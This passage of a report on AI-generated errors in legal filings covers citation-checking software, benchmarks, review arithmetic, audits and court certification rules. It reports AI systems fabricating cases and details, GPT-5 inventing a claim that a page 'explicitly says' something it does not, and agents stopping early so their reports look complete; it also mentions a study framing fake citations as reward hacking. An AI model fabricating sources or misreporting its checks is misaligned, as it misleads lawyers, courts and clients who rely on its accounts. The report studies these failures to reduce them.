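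An opponent or a judge also checks the document too late to help the lawyer, who has already signed and filed it. The lawyer's best remaining option is to report the error before anyone else does. In *Disruptive Resources v. Ballistic Barrier Products*, a Delaware patent case, a lawyer told the court that his use of AI had put multiple errors into the two sides' joint brief. The judge still ordered him to explain himself in writing, according to Choe-Groves's opinion. The lawyers in *Mata* had the same option for more than two months after Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find the cases.

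## How much of the checking can software do?

The lawyer in *Flycatcher* put his brief through three rounds of AI review and still filed it with citations to 14 nonexistent cases. A program that looked up each citation in a case law database would probably have flagged them before his opponent did. Such software already exists. Simple versions match citations against a database, and more advanced ones read the opinions.

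### Lookups and agents

A lookup first scans the draft for citations, identifying them by their volume number, reporter abbreviation and page number. It sends each one to a database, which returns the name of the case at that location or reports that it has none. The program then compares this name with the one in the draft, allowing for abbreviations. This exposes nonexistent cases and mismatched names, but not the other three types of error, because a lookup does not analyze the opinion's text.

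An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a search engine, and choose its next step based on what it has found. Liu and colleagues gave their agent eight possible actions, including looking up a citation, searching the web, opening an opinion and searching its text. After each action, the agent updates a list that marks every citation, quotation and holding as correct, wrong or undecided.

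For example, one brief attributed two phrases to "*Mohawk*, 130 S. Ct. at 608-09". This short form gives the quoted pages but not the page on which the decision begins, so a lookup of page 608 found nothing. A program that could only do that lookup would have reported a real Supreme Court case as missing. The agent instead tried page 599, found *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, opened the opinion and confirmed both phrases. It could not confirm that they were on the cited pages, because the copy it opened had no page numbers and a web search at the 28th of its 30 steps did not settle the question, so it left the page reference undecided.

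### The Princeton benchmark

To measure how well such agents work, Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a benchmark of 1,300 short texts. A thousand are excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, and the researchers planted errors of their five types in half of them. The other 300 are summaries of holdings that language models wrote for an earlier study. The researchers checked these summaries against Westlaw and found only 42 free of hallucinations. The full set has 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them with errors. The researchers tested the systems on 390 of the texts.

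They scored each system on recall and precision. Recall is the share of the errors that the software flags, equivalent to a human reviewer's detection rate. Precision is the share of its flags that are right. If a brief has 10 errors and a program flags 12 items, eight of which are real errors, its recall is 80% and its precision is 67%. A program can raise its recall by flagging more items, but this usually lowers its precision.

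| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without tools | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 as an agent | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as an agent | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B as an agent | 65.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% |

Access to tools raised GPT-5's recall by 26 percentage points. As an agent, GPT-5 found more errors than any other system, but most of its flags were wrong. About three-quarters of Claude Code's flags were right, but it missed more than a third of the errors. Claude Code is Anthropic's own agent software, while the other agents ran in a framework the researchers had set up.

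GPT-5's recall as an agent also depended heavily on the type of error. It found all of the nonexistent cases and mismatched names, 95.2% of the misquotations, 83.2% of the misrepresented holdings and only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. The result for misquotations is impressive because the researchers had replaced only one or two words with synonyms. A program that compares the two texts will catch such a change, which a tired reviewer could easily miss.

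The planted errors were easier to find than real ones for at least two reasons. The researchers made up citations to reporters that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", whereas the fake *Varghese* decision cited the real Federal Reporter. They also planted errors only in citations that CourtListener could find. In practice, a false quotation may be attributed to an unpublished decision that the software cannot open.

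The precision figures, however, may be too low. Liu and colleagues initially assumed that the original briefs contained no mistakes. When they reviewed some of GPT-5's apparent false alarms, they found more than ten real human errors, such as a citation to volume 216 instead of 276, and corrected their answer key. But they reviewed only flags for nonexistent cases, mismatched names and misquotations, so some of the flags on page numbers and holdings that they counted as false may also be right.

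### Why the agent missed errors

The result for page numbers is poor largely because some of CourtListener's copies don't have them. A more capable model would have the same problem with the same copies.

Other failures came from how the agent worked. In 36.7% of GPT-5's misses, it reached the limit of 30 steps before it had checked the item. It wasted many of these steps on repeated searches. In about 40% of the texts, it looked up the same citation more than once, often retrying after a dead end instead of classifying the citation as false. Sometimes it found a quotation, searched for it again in slightly different words, got no result and then treated its earlier finding as doubtful.

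Another 30.6% of the misses were reliability failures, in which the agent stopped before checking every citation, overlooked some of the text connected with one, or returned its answer in the wrong format. Early stopping is especially dangerous in an office because a report that lists no further errors looks the same whether the agent checked the last ten citations or never reached them. The agent's report should therefore list every item with its result, as a human reviewer's record does, and mark anything the software did not check.

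Long briefs would make these problems worse. The benchmark texts average about 3.5 citations, and GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps on each. At that rate, a brief with 40 citations would need roughly 175 steps. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations.

### Cases that the database does not have

An incomplete database causes false alarms as well as misses. The test texts contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors, GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, and Claude Code about 11%. The weaker models tended to treat a failed lookup as proof of fabrication, while the stronger ones searched other sources.

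GPT-5 could not find *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, in CourtListener, but accepted it after a web search found a federal court document that cited it. The case is real, but a citation in another document does not show what the opinion says, and a fabricated case can also be copied from one document to another. Claude Code tended to search for the case itself and did not verify the Westlaw number. This works if the database lists the case under another reference, but it could miss an error like the one in *Bevins*, where the lawyer gave one case the Westlaw number of another.

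Ovcharov, who works for a legal AI company, also got false alarms from a small database of Ukrainian law. A larger version rejected only four of 1,108 distinct citations. Two were clearly fabricated, such as article 393 of a Housing Code that ends at article 193. The third was a real provision that no decision in the database had cited. Ovcharov could not classify the fourth, which may have been a repealed article. Even with a very large database, a failed lookup can mean that the provision is fabricated, no longer in force, or missing from the database.

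Software for checking citations that identify works by title, author and venue, as academic citations usually do, has the same weakness. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), automatic verification agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because it could not tell a nonexistent source from one outside its databases. A language model with web search therefore re-examined the 31,980 citations that the first step had called fabricated or unverifiable. This division of work is sensible if the only question is whether a source exists. But the model did not re-examine the sources that the first step had confirmed, and a real source can still fail to support the claim it is cited for.

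The obstacle to automated checking is sometimes legal or commercial. A person can confirm a recent Canadian case with a simple search on CanLII, but when Liu and colleagues wrote about their benchmark in May 2026, CanLII did not allow AI agents to use its database.

Commercial checkers can draw on larger collections. LawSites' *Clearbrief launches cite check report* (2025) describes a product that works inside Microsoft Word, where it lists a draft's citations and flags missing cases, formatting errors and low "semantic scores", which may mean that a source does not support the sentence that cites it. The company says the product matches Westlaw numbers to cases in its own database, which would address a common cause of false alarms. It also says the checker cannot add hallucinations because it uses "classic" rather than generative AI. Even if that is true, it does not show how many errors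 the checker misses.

An ABA Journal overview of citation-checking tools advises lawyers to find out which case law databases each one uses. A buyer should also ask what share of each type of error the tool catches and what share of sound citations it wrongly flags. A non-exhaustive search in November 2026 found no independent test that reported these figures for a commercial checker.

### What a flag is worth when errors are rare

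About a quarter of the citations in the Princeton benchmark are wrong, but the error rate in most lawyers' briefs should be much lower. Suppose that 2% of the citations in a firm's briefs are wrong, or 20 in every 1,000. If Claude Code performed as well as it did on the benchmark, where its recall was 62.8%, it would flag about 13 of the 20. Its benchmark results also imply that it flags around 6.4% of sound citations, which would add about 63 false flags among the other 980. Only 13 of the 76 flags, or about one in six, would be right.

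The same calculation for the GPT-5 agent gives nearly 400 false flags and 17 true ones, so about one flag in 24 would be right. If 6.57% of the citations were wrong, as in the GPT-5.1 documents from the drafting experiment, about four in ten of Claude Code's flags would be right.

This illustration is rough because the researchers counted flagged passages, which do not correspond exactly to citations, and because real errors may be harder to find than planted ones. But when errors are rare, any checker that wrongly flags even a few percent of sound citations will produce mostly false alarms.

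A flag that is right one time in six is still worth investigating, since opening 76 citations takes much less work than opening 1,000. But a reviewer who has dismissed five false flags may dismiss the sixth without looking.

Seven of the 20 errors would be among the citations that Claude Code did not flag. In a brief with 40 citations, a 2% error rate gives a 55% chance of at least one error if errors occur independently. Correcting everything that Claude Code rightly flagged would reduce that chance to about 26%, so a lawyer who filed a brief just because the report had no flags would still be taking a considerable risk.

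### Can a model tell whether the opinion supports the sentence?

An agent checking a citation has to find the cited text and then assess whether it supports the passage. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested only the second step, by giving models the cited text. Verma, who works at Bloomberg, took about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs and altered some of them. Fourteen model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then assessed whether the cited text supported the passage. If the citation gave a page or page range, Verma supplied only those pages.

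When Verma replaced the citation with one to an unrelated case, the models caught 93% to 100% of the errors. When the replacement was another case cited in the same opinion, and so probably on a related subject, they caught 74% to 93%. When he kept the case and changed only the page, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The models' input included the page, so missing page numbers cannot explain these misses.

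One passage quoted a court as saying that statements "must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the cited page to one about competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 still accepted the citation and wrote that the page "explicitly says" something similar, although it does not. GPT-5 invented a justification like this in about two-thirds of its misses that Verma examined. A reviewer who reads the explanation instead of the page could be more confident in the false citation than before she ran the check.

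In 92% of the missed errors that involved a quotation, the quoted words were not on the cited page. An ordinary text search would have found no match and could have flagged the error without a language model. Software that checks quotations should run this search first and use a model only to handle mismatches caused by brackets, ellipses and scanning errors.

With stricter instructions, the models caught more errors but also flagged more sound citations. When Verma told GPT-5 to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on the right subject, the share of wrong pages it caught in opinions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%. The share of sound citations it flagged also rose, from 11.6% to 16.9%. Newer or larger models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 4.1% of the sound citations in opinions, the lowest share, but it also caught the fewest wrong pages,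 at 36.5%.

Some of these apparent misses may not be mistakes, since a neighbouring page of the same opinion can also support the point. When three legal analysts labelled a small sample, they agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time. A wrong page is also often a minor error. The test still shows that models can mistake a text on the right subject for one that supports the claim. A model could make the same mistake with *Singh v. Gonzales*, the immigration case in Mr. K.'s paragraph, which mentioned credibility and translation but decided something else.

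### Claims that the opinion never mentions

In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) created 3,396 short descriptions of decisions by New York's highest court and gave seven models each description with the whole opinion. The models had to classify each description as accurate, contradicting the decision, or adding something that the decision did not contain.

The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, got 97% right, though it was used to build the test, which may have given it an advantage. Overall, the seven models accepted 4.3% of the claims that the opinion contradicted and 15.4% of the claims that were absent from it. For absent claims, the rate ranged from 3.7% for Gemini 3 Flash to 48.8% for Llama 3.3. The models did worst when a description said that the court had discussed an earlier case but the opinion never mentioned that case. They also had some trouble telling the majority's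 view from a dissent, and a search for the quoted words would not reveal the difference either.

A model can detect that an opinion contradicts a claim when it reaches the relevant sentence. To establish that the claim is absent, it has to check the entire opinion without counting a similar statement as a match. AI drafts often add plausible details to real cases, so a checker has to be able to detect claims that the opinion doesn't contain.

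In Demir's multiple-choice test, the text-generating models chose a wrong holding instead of "none" 38% to 86% of the time when the right one was missing. Demir also tested four decision models, which are built on language models but return a probability for each of a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. TypeSafe released the first one, Jev, in September 2026. Jev was the most cautious system in the test, choosing a wrong holding 30% of the time when the right one was missing. But it also answered "none" to 26% of the questions that did have a correct option, while no text-generating model did so on more than 8%.

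Combining the two kinds of model worked better than using either alone. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone gave a wrong holding for 18.4% of the questions. When Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model from Perplexity agreed, the rate fell to 9.4%. However, the share of questions sent to a person unnecessarily, when the right holding was available, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The share of correct answers hardly changed.

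A law office should usually accept the unnecessary checks, since each one takes only a lookup, while a wrong citation can lead to sanctions. Demir also calculated the best policy if a wrong citation counted as ten times as bad as an unnecessary check. For most pairs of models, that policy sent more than half of the questions to a person and reduced wrong answers to about 2% or less. The factor of ten is only an example, and no one seems to have measured the right figure for legal work.

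The exact percentages may not carry over to cite-checking because the test was multiple-choice and the models ran at low reasoning settings. In practice, a checker can also open the cited case, while these models were given only an excerpt of the citing opinion.

### Why an AI checker may repeat the drafter's mistakes

Language models learn a lot of case law during training, and they may rely on it even when it conflicts with the text they are given. Demir found that the strongest models, shown only a case's citation, picked its holding about three times in four, compared with one in five for guessing.

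In the New York test, one decision upheld a conviction under section 600(2)(a) of the state's Vehicle and Traffic Law. The models often accepted a description of the case as one about leaving the scene of an accident with injuries. The section covers that offense, but that information is not in the opinion. Many lawyers would accept the description too, so this error is harmless. Relying on background knowledge is more dangerous when a draft cites a case for a familiar rule that the case does not contain. The model that wrote the draft may have attached the rule to the wrong case because the two seemed related, and a checker trained on similar text may accept the citation for the same reason.

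Using a different model to check the draft reduces this risk. Only eight of the 3,396 New York descriptions misled all seven models, although 290 misled at least three. Different models can still make the same mistake. In one of Demir's questions, all six text-generating models chose the same wrong holding, while three of the four decision models correctly answered "none". None of these studies compared how well a model checks its own drafts with how well it checks another model's, so the size of the risk is unknown.

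### Which checks to give to software

Software can take over a check when its result depends on an exact match with a reliable source. For other checks, it can only help a person decide where to look first.

| Check | What software can do | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The case exists, and its name and number match | Confirm exact matches | Resolve failed lookups and partial matches |
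| The quoted words are in the opinion | Compare the texts | Check altered quotations and whose words they are |
| The cited page is right | Confirm it if the copy has page numbers | Find a copy with page numbers if it does not |
| The opinion supports the sentence | Put doubtful citations at the top of the list | Read every opinion, including those without flags |
| Nothing important is missing | Suggest further cases or arguments | Do separate research and ask the client |

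The evidence for the last row is the weakest. None of these tests included a planted overruled case or a deliberately omitted exception, and the CourtListener data available to the researchers' agents did not show whether a decision was still good law. A high score on LePhantomCite does not show that an agent can do a full cite-check.

In Mr. K.'s paragraph, a lookup would have found no match for *Eduardo*. A text comparison would have shown that the quoted sentence was not in *Kamalthas*. With a copy that had page numbers, it would also have shown that the words from *Bandari* were on page 1166. *Singh* would have passed the lookup, and the paragraph didn't quote it, so there was no text to compare. An agent might have flagged *Singh*, but a lawyer would still have to read the opinion to be sure it concerned a late request to reopen a case.

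## Which review processes reduce the errors that get through?

The number of wrong citations left in a filing depends on how many citations it has, what share of them were wrong in the draft, and what share of the wrong ones the review finds. A firm or clinic can reduce that number by citing fewer cases, starting from a more accurate draft, helping the reviewer find more errors, or adding another review.

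### The arithmetic of surviving errors

A draft contains np bad citations on average, and np(1 − d) of them survive the review. A lawyer about to sign mostly wants to know whether this particular brief is clean. If every citation has the same chance of being wrong and errors occur independently, the chance that at least one bad citation survives is:

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

Here p(1 − d) is the chance that a given citation is wrong and the reviewer misses it. Subtracting this from one gives the chance that the citation is right or the reviewer catches the error, and raising the result to the power n gives the chance that none of the n citations is a missed error.

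For a brief with 30 citations and the 6.57% error rate that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1, the results are:

| Review | Bad citations left, on average | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.97 | 87% |
| One reviewer who finds 90% | 0.20 | 18% |
| A second reviewer who finds half of what the first missed | 0.10 | 9% |
| Two independent reviewers who each find 90% | 0.02 | 2% |

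The detection rates in this table are assumptions, and 90% may be too high. The doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught 35% of the errors at best. At that rate, the brief would have a 73% chance of going out with a bad citation.

Real errors also cluster, because a model that has no authority for one point may invent several cases to support it. Suppose the 30 citations fell into ten groups of three, and each group was either all sound or all false. The average number of errors would stay the same, but the chance of at least one in the unreviewed draft would drop from 87% to 49%. The formula therefore probably overstates how many briefs contain an error and understates how many errors the worst ones contain. It also leaves out omissions, because it counts only errors in citations.

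### Spot checks and audits

A partner who is short of time may check ten of a brief's 30 citations and file it if all ten are sound. If one of the 30 is bad, a random sample of ten will miss it two times in three. If two are bad, the sample will miss both 44% of the time. The partner would have to check 27 citations to have a 90% chance of including a single bad one. Choosing the obscure cases on the disputed point improves the odds, but the partner still files the other citations unchecked.

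Sampling works much better as an audit of many documents. Suppose a firm draws 300 citations at random from a year of filings and checks each one thoroughly. If six are wrong, the estimated error rate is 2%, and the true rate is probably between 0.7% and 4.3%. If none is wrong, the true rate is probably below 1%. The audit estimates p(1 − d), the share of citations that were wrong and got through. It cannot show that a particular filing is free of errors, because even at a 1% error rate, a brief with 30 citations has a 26% chance of containing at least one wrong citation.

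A firm could repeat the audit after changing its process to see whether the change helped, but it would need a large sample. To reliably detect a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1%, it would have to check about 2,300 citations before the change and 2,300 after. A small clinic will never have that many, though several clinics could pool their results.

Federal rules require US laboratories that screen cervical smears for cancer to re-examine at least 10% of the smears that the first screener called negative. The sample must include both random cases and cases from high-risk patients. A law office could likewise recheck a sample of the citations that a reviewer marked as correct, because nobody would otherwise look at them again.

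### Starting with fewer errors

Citing fewer cases is the simplest way to let fewer errors through. If one reviewer finds 90% of the errors, cutting the brief from 30 citations to 20 lowers the chance of a surviving error from 18% to 12%. Lawyers often cite three or four decisions for a settled rule when one would do, and an AI system asked for support will supply ten. Removing the extra citations also gives the reviewer more time to check the others.

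In this example, switching to a model that makes fewer errors would help more than adding a second reviewer who finds half of what the first missed. At the 1.23% error rate of the best GPT-4o version, with the same brief and reviewer, there would be a less than 4% chance that an error gets through. This assumes the reviewer would still find 90% of errors, which may not hold, since people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

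A firm can also require the drafter to attach the page of the opinion or record that supports each sentence, with the passage marked, before the draft goes to the reviewer. The reviewer then doesn't have to search for the source, so she is more likely to read it. The drafter also has to find a source for each sentence, and a fabricated case has no page to attach. The attachment should come from the database or the client's file, because a model that supplies the passage itself may invent it, as GPT-5 did when it defended wrong page references in Verma's test.

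The rule works best if any statement without a source is removed from the draft by default. A case that a lawyer searches for and can't find, as happened to Schwartz with *Varghese*, would then be removed.

In a clinic, drafting from a structured record of the client's answers has a similar effect on facts, although someone still has to check the record.

### A reviewer who did not write the draft

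A colleague who opens the cited cases for the first time can catch errors that the person who prompted the AI system may miss. The person who prompted it has already decided that the draft is roughly right, and may remember checking a case when she checked only part of what the draft says about it. Ehrlich nearly filed an invented quotation for this reason.

The lawyer who interviewed the client knows things that no colleague can look up. It therefore seems sensible for the drafter to check the brief's facts against the record and for someone else to check the citations. The evidence for this division of labour is indirect, since it comes from the studies of medical notes.

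A second reviewer helps only if she finds errors that the first one missed. Suppose a brief contains nine errors that any careful reader would find and one misrepresented holding that sounds right to everyone in the field. Two careful reviewers would each find the same nine errors, so their combined detection rate would still be 90%. Giving them different tasks makes them less likely to miss the same errors. One could compare each citation with its source, while the other reads the brief as opposing counsel would and looks for contrary cases.

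People also check less carefully when they know that someone else is checking. If two independent reviewers each find 70% of the errors, they find 91% between them, barely more than one reviewer who finds 90%. In *Withers* and *Lexos*, adding lawyers to the filing did not produce a working check.

Hospitals have long used double checks, but *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed studies of nurses who check drugs in pairs and found insufficient evidence that pairs make fewer errors than a nurse alone. One likely reason is that the second nurse often hears the first nurse's answer before looking. A second legal reviewer who sees the first reviewer's results is in the same position, so she should get the draft and the sources without those results.

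Having several experts read a document does not amount to several checks if they all trust its source, as happened with a notice from the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The 2024 notice reminded lawyers to check their filings but cited the wrong rule. National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* (2026) explains that a digit was apparently missing, so the citation led to a rule about bankruptcy appeals instead of one about lawyers' conduct. The law firm King & Spalding repeated the wrong citation in its analysis, and another judge referred to it when discussing lawyers' duties. Nothing suggests that AI caused the error, which was still on the court's website more than two years later.

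Demir offers some evidence that a sufficiently different checker helps. In his test, requiring a second model of a different type to agree stopped about half of the first model's wrong answers, a share similar to that stopped by the less effective second reviewer in the table. Two people may be more or less likely to miss the same errors than these two models were.

### Helping the reviewer find more

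#### Judging before seeing the answer

Reviewers usually read the sentence in the draft, then open the case and look for something that matches. A reviewer could instead read the opinion first, write down in one sentence what the court decided, and only then compare her sentence with the draft. For *Singh v. Gonzales* in Mr. K.'s paragraph, she would have written something like "whether to excuse a late request to reopen" and noticed at once that the draft cited the case for translation errors.

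An experiment with people who used AI advice to make healthier meals supports having lawyers write down a case's holding before they read the draft. A lawyer who writes it afterward will mostly copy the draft. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made participants think before they could accept the advice, for example by asking for their own decision first. These designs reduced overreliance on wrong advice more than showing the AI's explanation did. Participants liked them less, so an office that adopts the method should expect complaints and shortcuts.

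#### Checklists

The best-known evidence for checklists comes from surgery. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) studied eight hospitals before and after they introduced a checklist. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications fell from 11% to 7%. But *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) found no significant fall in deaths at 101 hospitals after the province introduced them.

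The hospitals in the 2009 study had volunteered and received help with the change, while those in Ontario were mostly following a requirement. That may explain some of the difference, though Ontario's death rate was also lower to begin with. The lesson for a law office is probably that a form with boxes for "citations checked" will achieve little. A useful item requires information that a person can get only by doing the check, such as the page where the quotation appears or the date of the latest decision that criticised the case.

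Robinson and colleagues recommend that firms adopt written protocols, monitor and enforce them, and require staff to certify periodically that they use AI properly. An annual certificate is likely to have less effect than a record for each document, because the person signing it is not reviewing a particular brief when she signs. The lawyer in *Withers* broke the firm's written policy and could presumably have signed an annual certificate too.

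#### Limits on workload

Liu and colleagues report that lawyers who filed false citations have told several courts they lacked time to check them. This is partly an excuse, but a reviewer with 80 citations to check by five o'clock will skip steps. Laboratories limit workloads more strictly. US rules forbid anyone to examine more than 100 cervical smears by eye in 24 hours, and each laboratory must set lower limits for individual staff based on their performance.

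Confirming that a case exists may take a minute and reading it may take an hour, so a limit of 100 citations a day would make no sense for lawyers. A firm could instead set an internal deadline, such as noon on the day before filing, after which nobody may add an authority unless someone has time to read it. It could also check whether its audits find more errors in filings that reached the reviewer late. A clinic supervisor who receives letters from 30 students in one afternoon needs a limit on workload more than most reviewers do, and may have to ask the clinic to take fewer clients to get one.

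#### No edits after the check

A review can't catch errors introduced after it ends. Suppose a reviewer corrects every mistake in a 30-citation brief, and the lawyer then asks an AI system to shorten it. If the system rewrites five of the citations with the same 6.57% error rate, the finished brief has a 29% chance of containing at least one bad citation. The real error rate for this kind of editing is unknown and may be much lower. But if the lawyer's account of *Kosel Equity* is accurate, such an edit caused all the damage in that case.

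Firms can prevent errors from being introduced after review by locking the text once the reviewer has finished. Anyone who then has to change it compares the new version with the checked one and sends every altered passage back to the reviewer. The rule should also apply to a partner's last-minute edits, since people make late mistakes too. This is one of the easiest measures to justify because it uses ordinary document software and protects work the firm has already done.

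### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A firm can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by giving them practice documents with seeded errors. None of the measures above provides this figure. Airports test screeners in a similar way, using software that adds the image of a weapon to an X-ray of a real bag. The screener learns afterwards that it was a test. These tests measure performance and also mean that screeners see threat images more often, which may help them stay alert.

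A test of how well reviewers catch errors planted in legal drafts needs more than a handful of them. If a reviewer finds 16 out of 20, her measured rate is 80%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, so the firm should combine the results of several reviewers. The planted errors should resemble real ones, with plausible case names and citations to real law reporters, and should include omissions. A document with planted errors must never reach a court, so the safest method is to use copies of briefs from cases that have ended.

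Two independent reviews of the same draft can give a rough estimate of how many errors remain, without planted errors. Suppose one reviewer finds eight errors and the other finds six, with four in common. The second reviewer found four of the first one's eight, so her detection rate is about 50%, and her six errors suggest a total of about 12. Together they found ten, so about two remain. This method, which biologists use to count animals, assumes that the reviewers miss different things. If both overlook the same hard errors, the true number is higher.

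### Where to spend the reviewers' time

Most offices cannot apply every measure to every document. If 100 briefs have 30 citations each and a first reviewer finds 90% of the citation errors, a second reviewer who finds half of the rest would remove about ten errors if the initial error rate was 6.57%, but only about two if it was 1.23%. Stricter review should go first to documents with more errors, and to those where an error does more harm or where nobody else will notice it. A tenant's sworn declaration may deserve a second reader more than a long brief in a dispute between two large companies, even if the declaration cites no cases.

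A supervising lawyer can sort documents by risk only if she knows how they were written. Robinson and colleagues recommend protocols that would require staff to tell partners or supervising lawyers when they have used AI. A useful disclosure would name the tool and the passages where it was used, since "AI assisted with this draft" could mean anything from correcting spelling to writing the whole argument.

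Running software before the human review can raise or lower the share of errors caught. In the Princeton benchmark, Claude Code caught 62.8% of the planted errors. If a reviewer then finds 90% of the rest, the combined detection rate is about 96%. If a clean report makes the reviewer less careful, so that she finds only 70% of the rest, the combined rate is about 89%, slightly below the 90% she would catch by reviewing carefully without software. One way to keep the benefit is to have the software check for non-existent cases and altered quotations first, but hide its opinion on whether each case supports the argument until the reviewer has written down her own.

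### Certification and disclosure orders

Courts and legislatures can require a check but cannot see whether it happened. A certification rule requires the signer to state that someone has verified the filing. It reduces errors only if it leads people to check when they otherwise would not have, or to check more thoroughly. A disclosure rule requires filers to say that they used AI, which may alert the judge and the opponent.

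In January 2026, the state trial courts in Miami-Dade County issued an order covering both lawyers and self-represented litigants, Eleventh Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Disclosure of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants* (2026). Anyone who used generative AI to prepare a filing had to disclose this on the face of the document and certify that they had independently verified all its facts, authorities and citations. In May, Miami-Dade and neighbouring Broward County issued matching orders, as WLRN's *Broward, Miami Dade courts issue order transparency on AI usage* (2026) reports.

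They lasted less than a month. On May 28, the Supreme Court of Florida (2026), in *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings*, called the local orders reasonable but said they had created a patchwork of different obligations. From June 15, it barred Florida courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements. Everyone who signs a filing now represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", whether or not they used AI. The new wording is simpler but covers less than the Miami-Dade certificate, which also applied to facts.

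Other courts have chosen different wording, which affects the kinds of error a signer has to look for:

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What the signer vouches for | Real case that does not support the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | In force since June 15, 2026 | Authorities exist and are accurately cited | Unclear |
| Ontario | In force since September 1, 2026 | Authorities in a written argument are genuine and support the point | Covered |
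| California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | A responsible attorney has personally verified every citation | Probably covered |
| Federal Tenth Circuit | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | A person has verified existence, quotations and support | Covered |
| Texas | Proposed, no final order | Citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Covered only if the holding is fabricated |

Ontario has a similar rule for expert witnesses, who must certify the authorities and documents behind their opinions (Mondaq's *Ontario's New AI Rules*). Such a rule would have covered an expert like the one in *Kohls v. Ellison*, whose declaration cited invented articles.

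California's governor signed SB 574 on September 30, 2026. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), has separate provisions on AI and on citations. Lawyers who use generative AI must take reasonable steps to verify its output, correct errors, and disclose its use to the court for all documents they submit. Whether or not anyone used AI, no paper filed in court may contain a citation that "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading has not personally verified".

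In August, legislators deleted "read" from the rule's earlier wording, "personally read and verified", according to ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide whether to put personal citation verification*. A lawyer might now argue that looking up the case is enough. Mondaq's *California Enacts Rules Governing Lawyers' Use Of Generative AI* (2026) interprets the rule to mean that the responsible attorney cannot rely solely on someone else's check, and that verification may include confirming that the authority supports the point.

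Requiring partners to check citations could improve checking in firms where they sign without opening the cases, but it could weaken checking if a firm drops the associate's cite-check because the partner now has to do one. The rule guarantees at most one check. It doesn't cover disclosures or papers from discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial), although the duty to verify AI output still applies to them.

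The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would require lawyers to make sure that no authority they cite to a court is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context". Lawyers would also have to verify authorities they cite to clients and other parties, including in letters that court rules don't cover. A second round of public comment closed on August 6, 2026, and the changes need the state supreme court's approval.

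The Supreme Court of Texas gave preliminary approval to its rule in June and expected it to take effect on October 1. Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026) reports that the court had not issued a final order by December 1. The court's *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) explains that the rule is not meant to govern disputes over how to interpret real authorities. This avoids punishing lawyers for weak arguments, but a lawyer who misrepresents a case could defend it as an aggressive reading.

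#### Do the certificates add anything?

Critics object that lawyers already have these duties. An article in The Texas Lawbook called the Fifth Circuit's 2023 proposal for a certificate largely redundant and warned of side disputes over the certificate itself. The Fifth Circuit dropped the proposal in 2024. In February 2026 it sanctioned a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* for submitting unverified AI-generated briefing and not being candid about it. Courts can evidently punish this conduct without a certificate, but we can't tell from this case whether a certificate would have prevented it.

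Certificates have the advantage of being specific. Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry, and a lawyer can persuade himself that three rounds of AI review are reasonable. The Tenth Circuit's rule requires a human to have verified each citation, which would rule out the argument in *Bunce* that the judge's order did not clearly require human verification. A specific rule may also reach people who do not know that AI invents cases. New York's Part 161 requires lawyers and parties who plan to use AI to understand its capabilities and limitations, according to Black (2026), in *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*.

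A signed certificate of review is weak evidence that anyone did the review, because a lawyer can sign it without reading the brief. A well-known 2012 paper claimed that people report more honestly if they sign a form before filling it in, but larger experiments later failed to find the effect, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021. Those experiments concerned lying rather than carelessness, but they suggest that changing the position or wording of a signature may do little to improve review.

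Rules that apply to every filing seem better than those triggered by AI use, because the signer may not know that a colleague used AI, and human errors mislead judges too. The judges in *LNU* likewise imposed sanctions for breaches of duties that apply however a lawyer prepares a paper, not for the use of AI (WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026)). The Tenth Circuit first proposed a rule for AI-assisted documents and extended it to all filings after public comment. Similarly, the federal court for eastern Texas had a verification rule only for people without lawyers until October 2025, when it moved to include lawyers because they too were relying on AI (JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* (2025)).

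Disclosing AI use is harder to defend as a way to reduce errors. The notice helps an opponent decide which briefs to examine closely only if some filings lack it. If almost every lawyer uses AI for something, almost every filing will carry it. Lawyers who fear extra scrutiny may also leave the notice out, and some of them may not have checked their drafts.

### Do sanctions deter?

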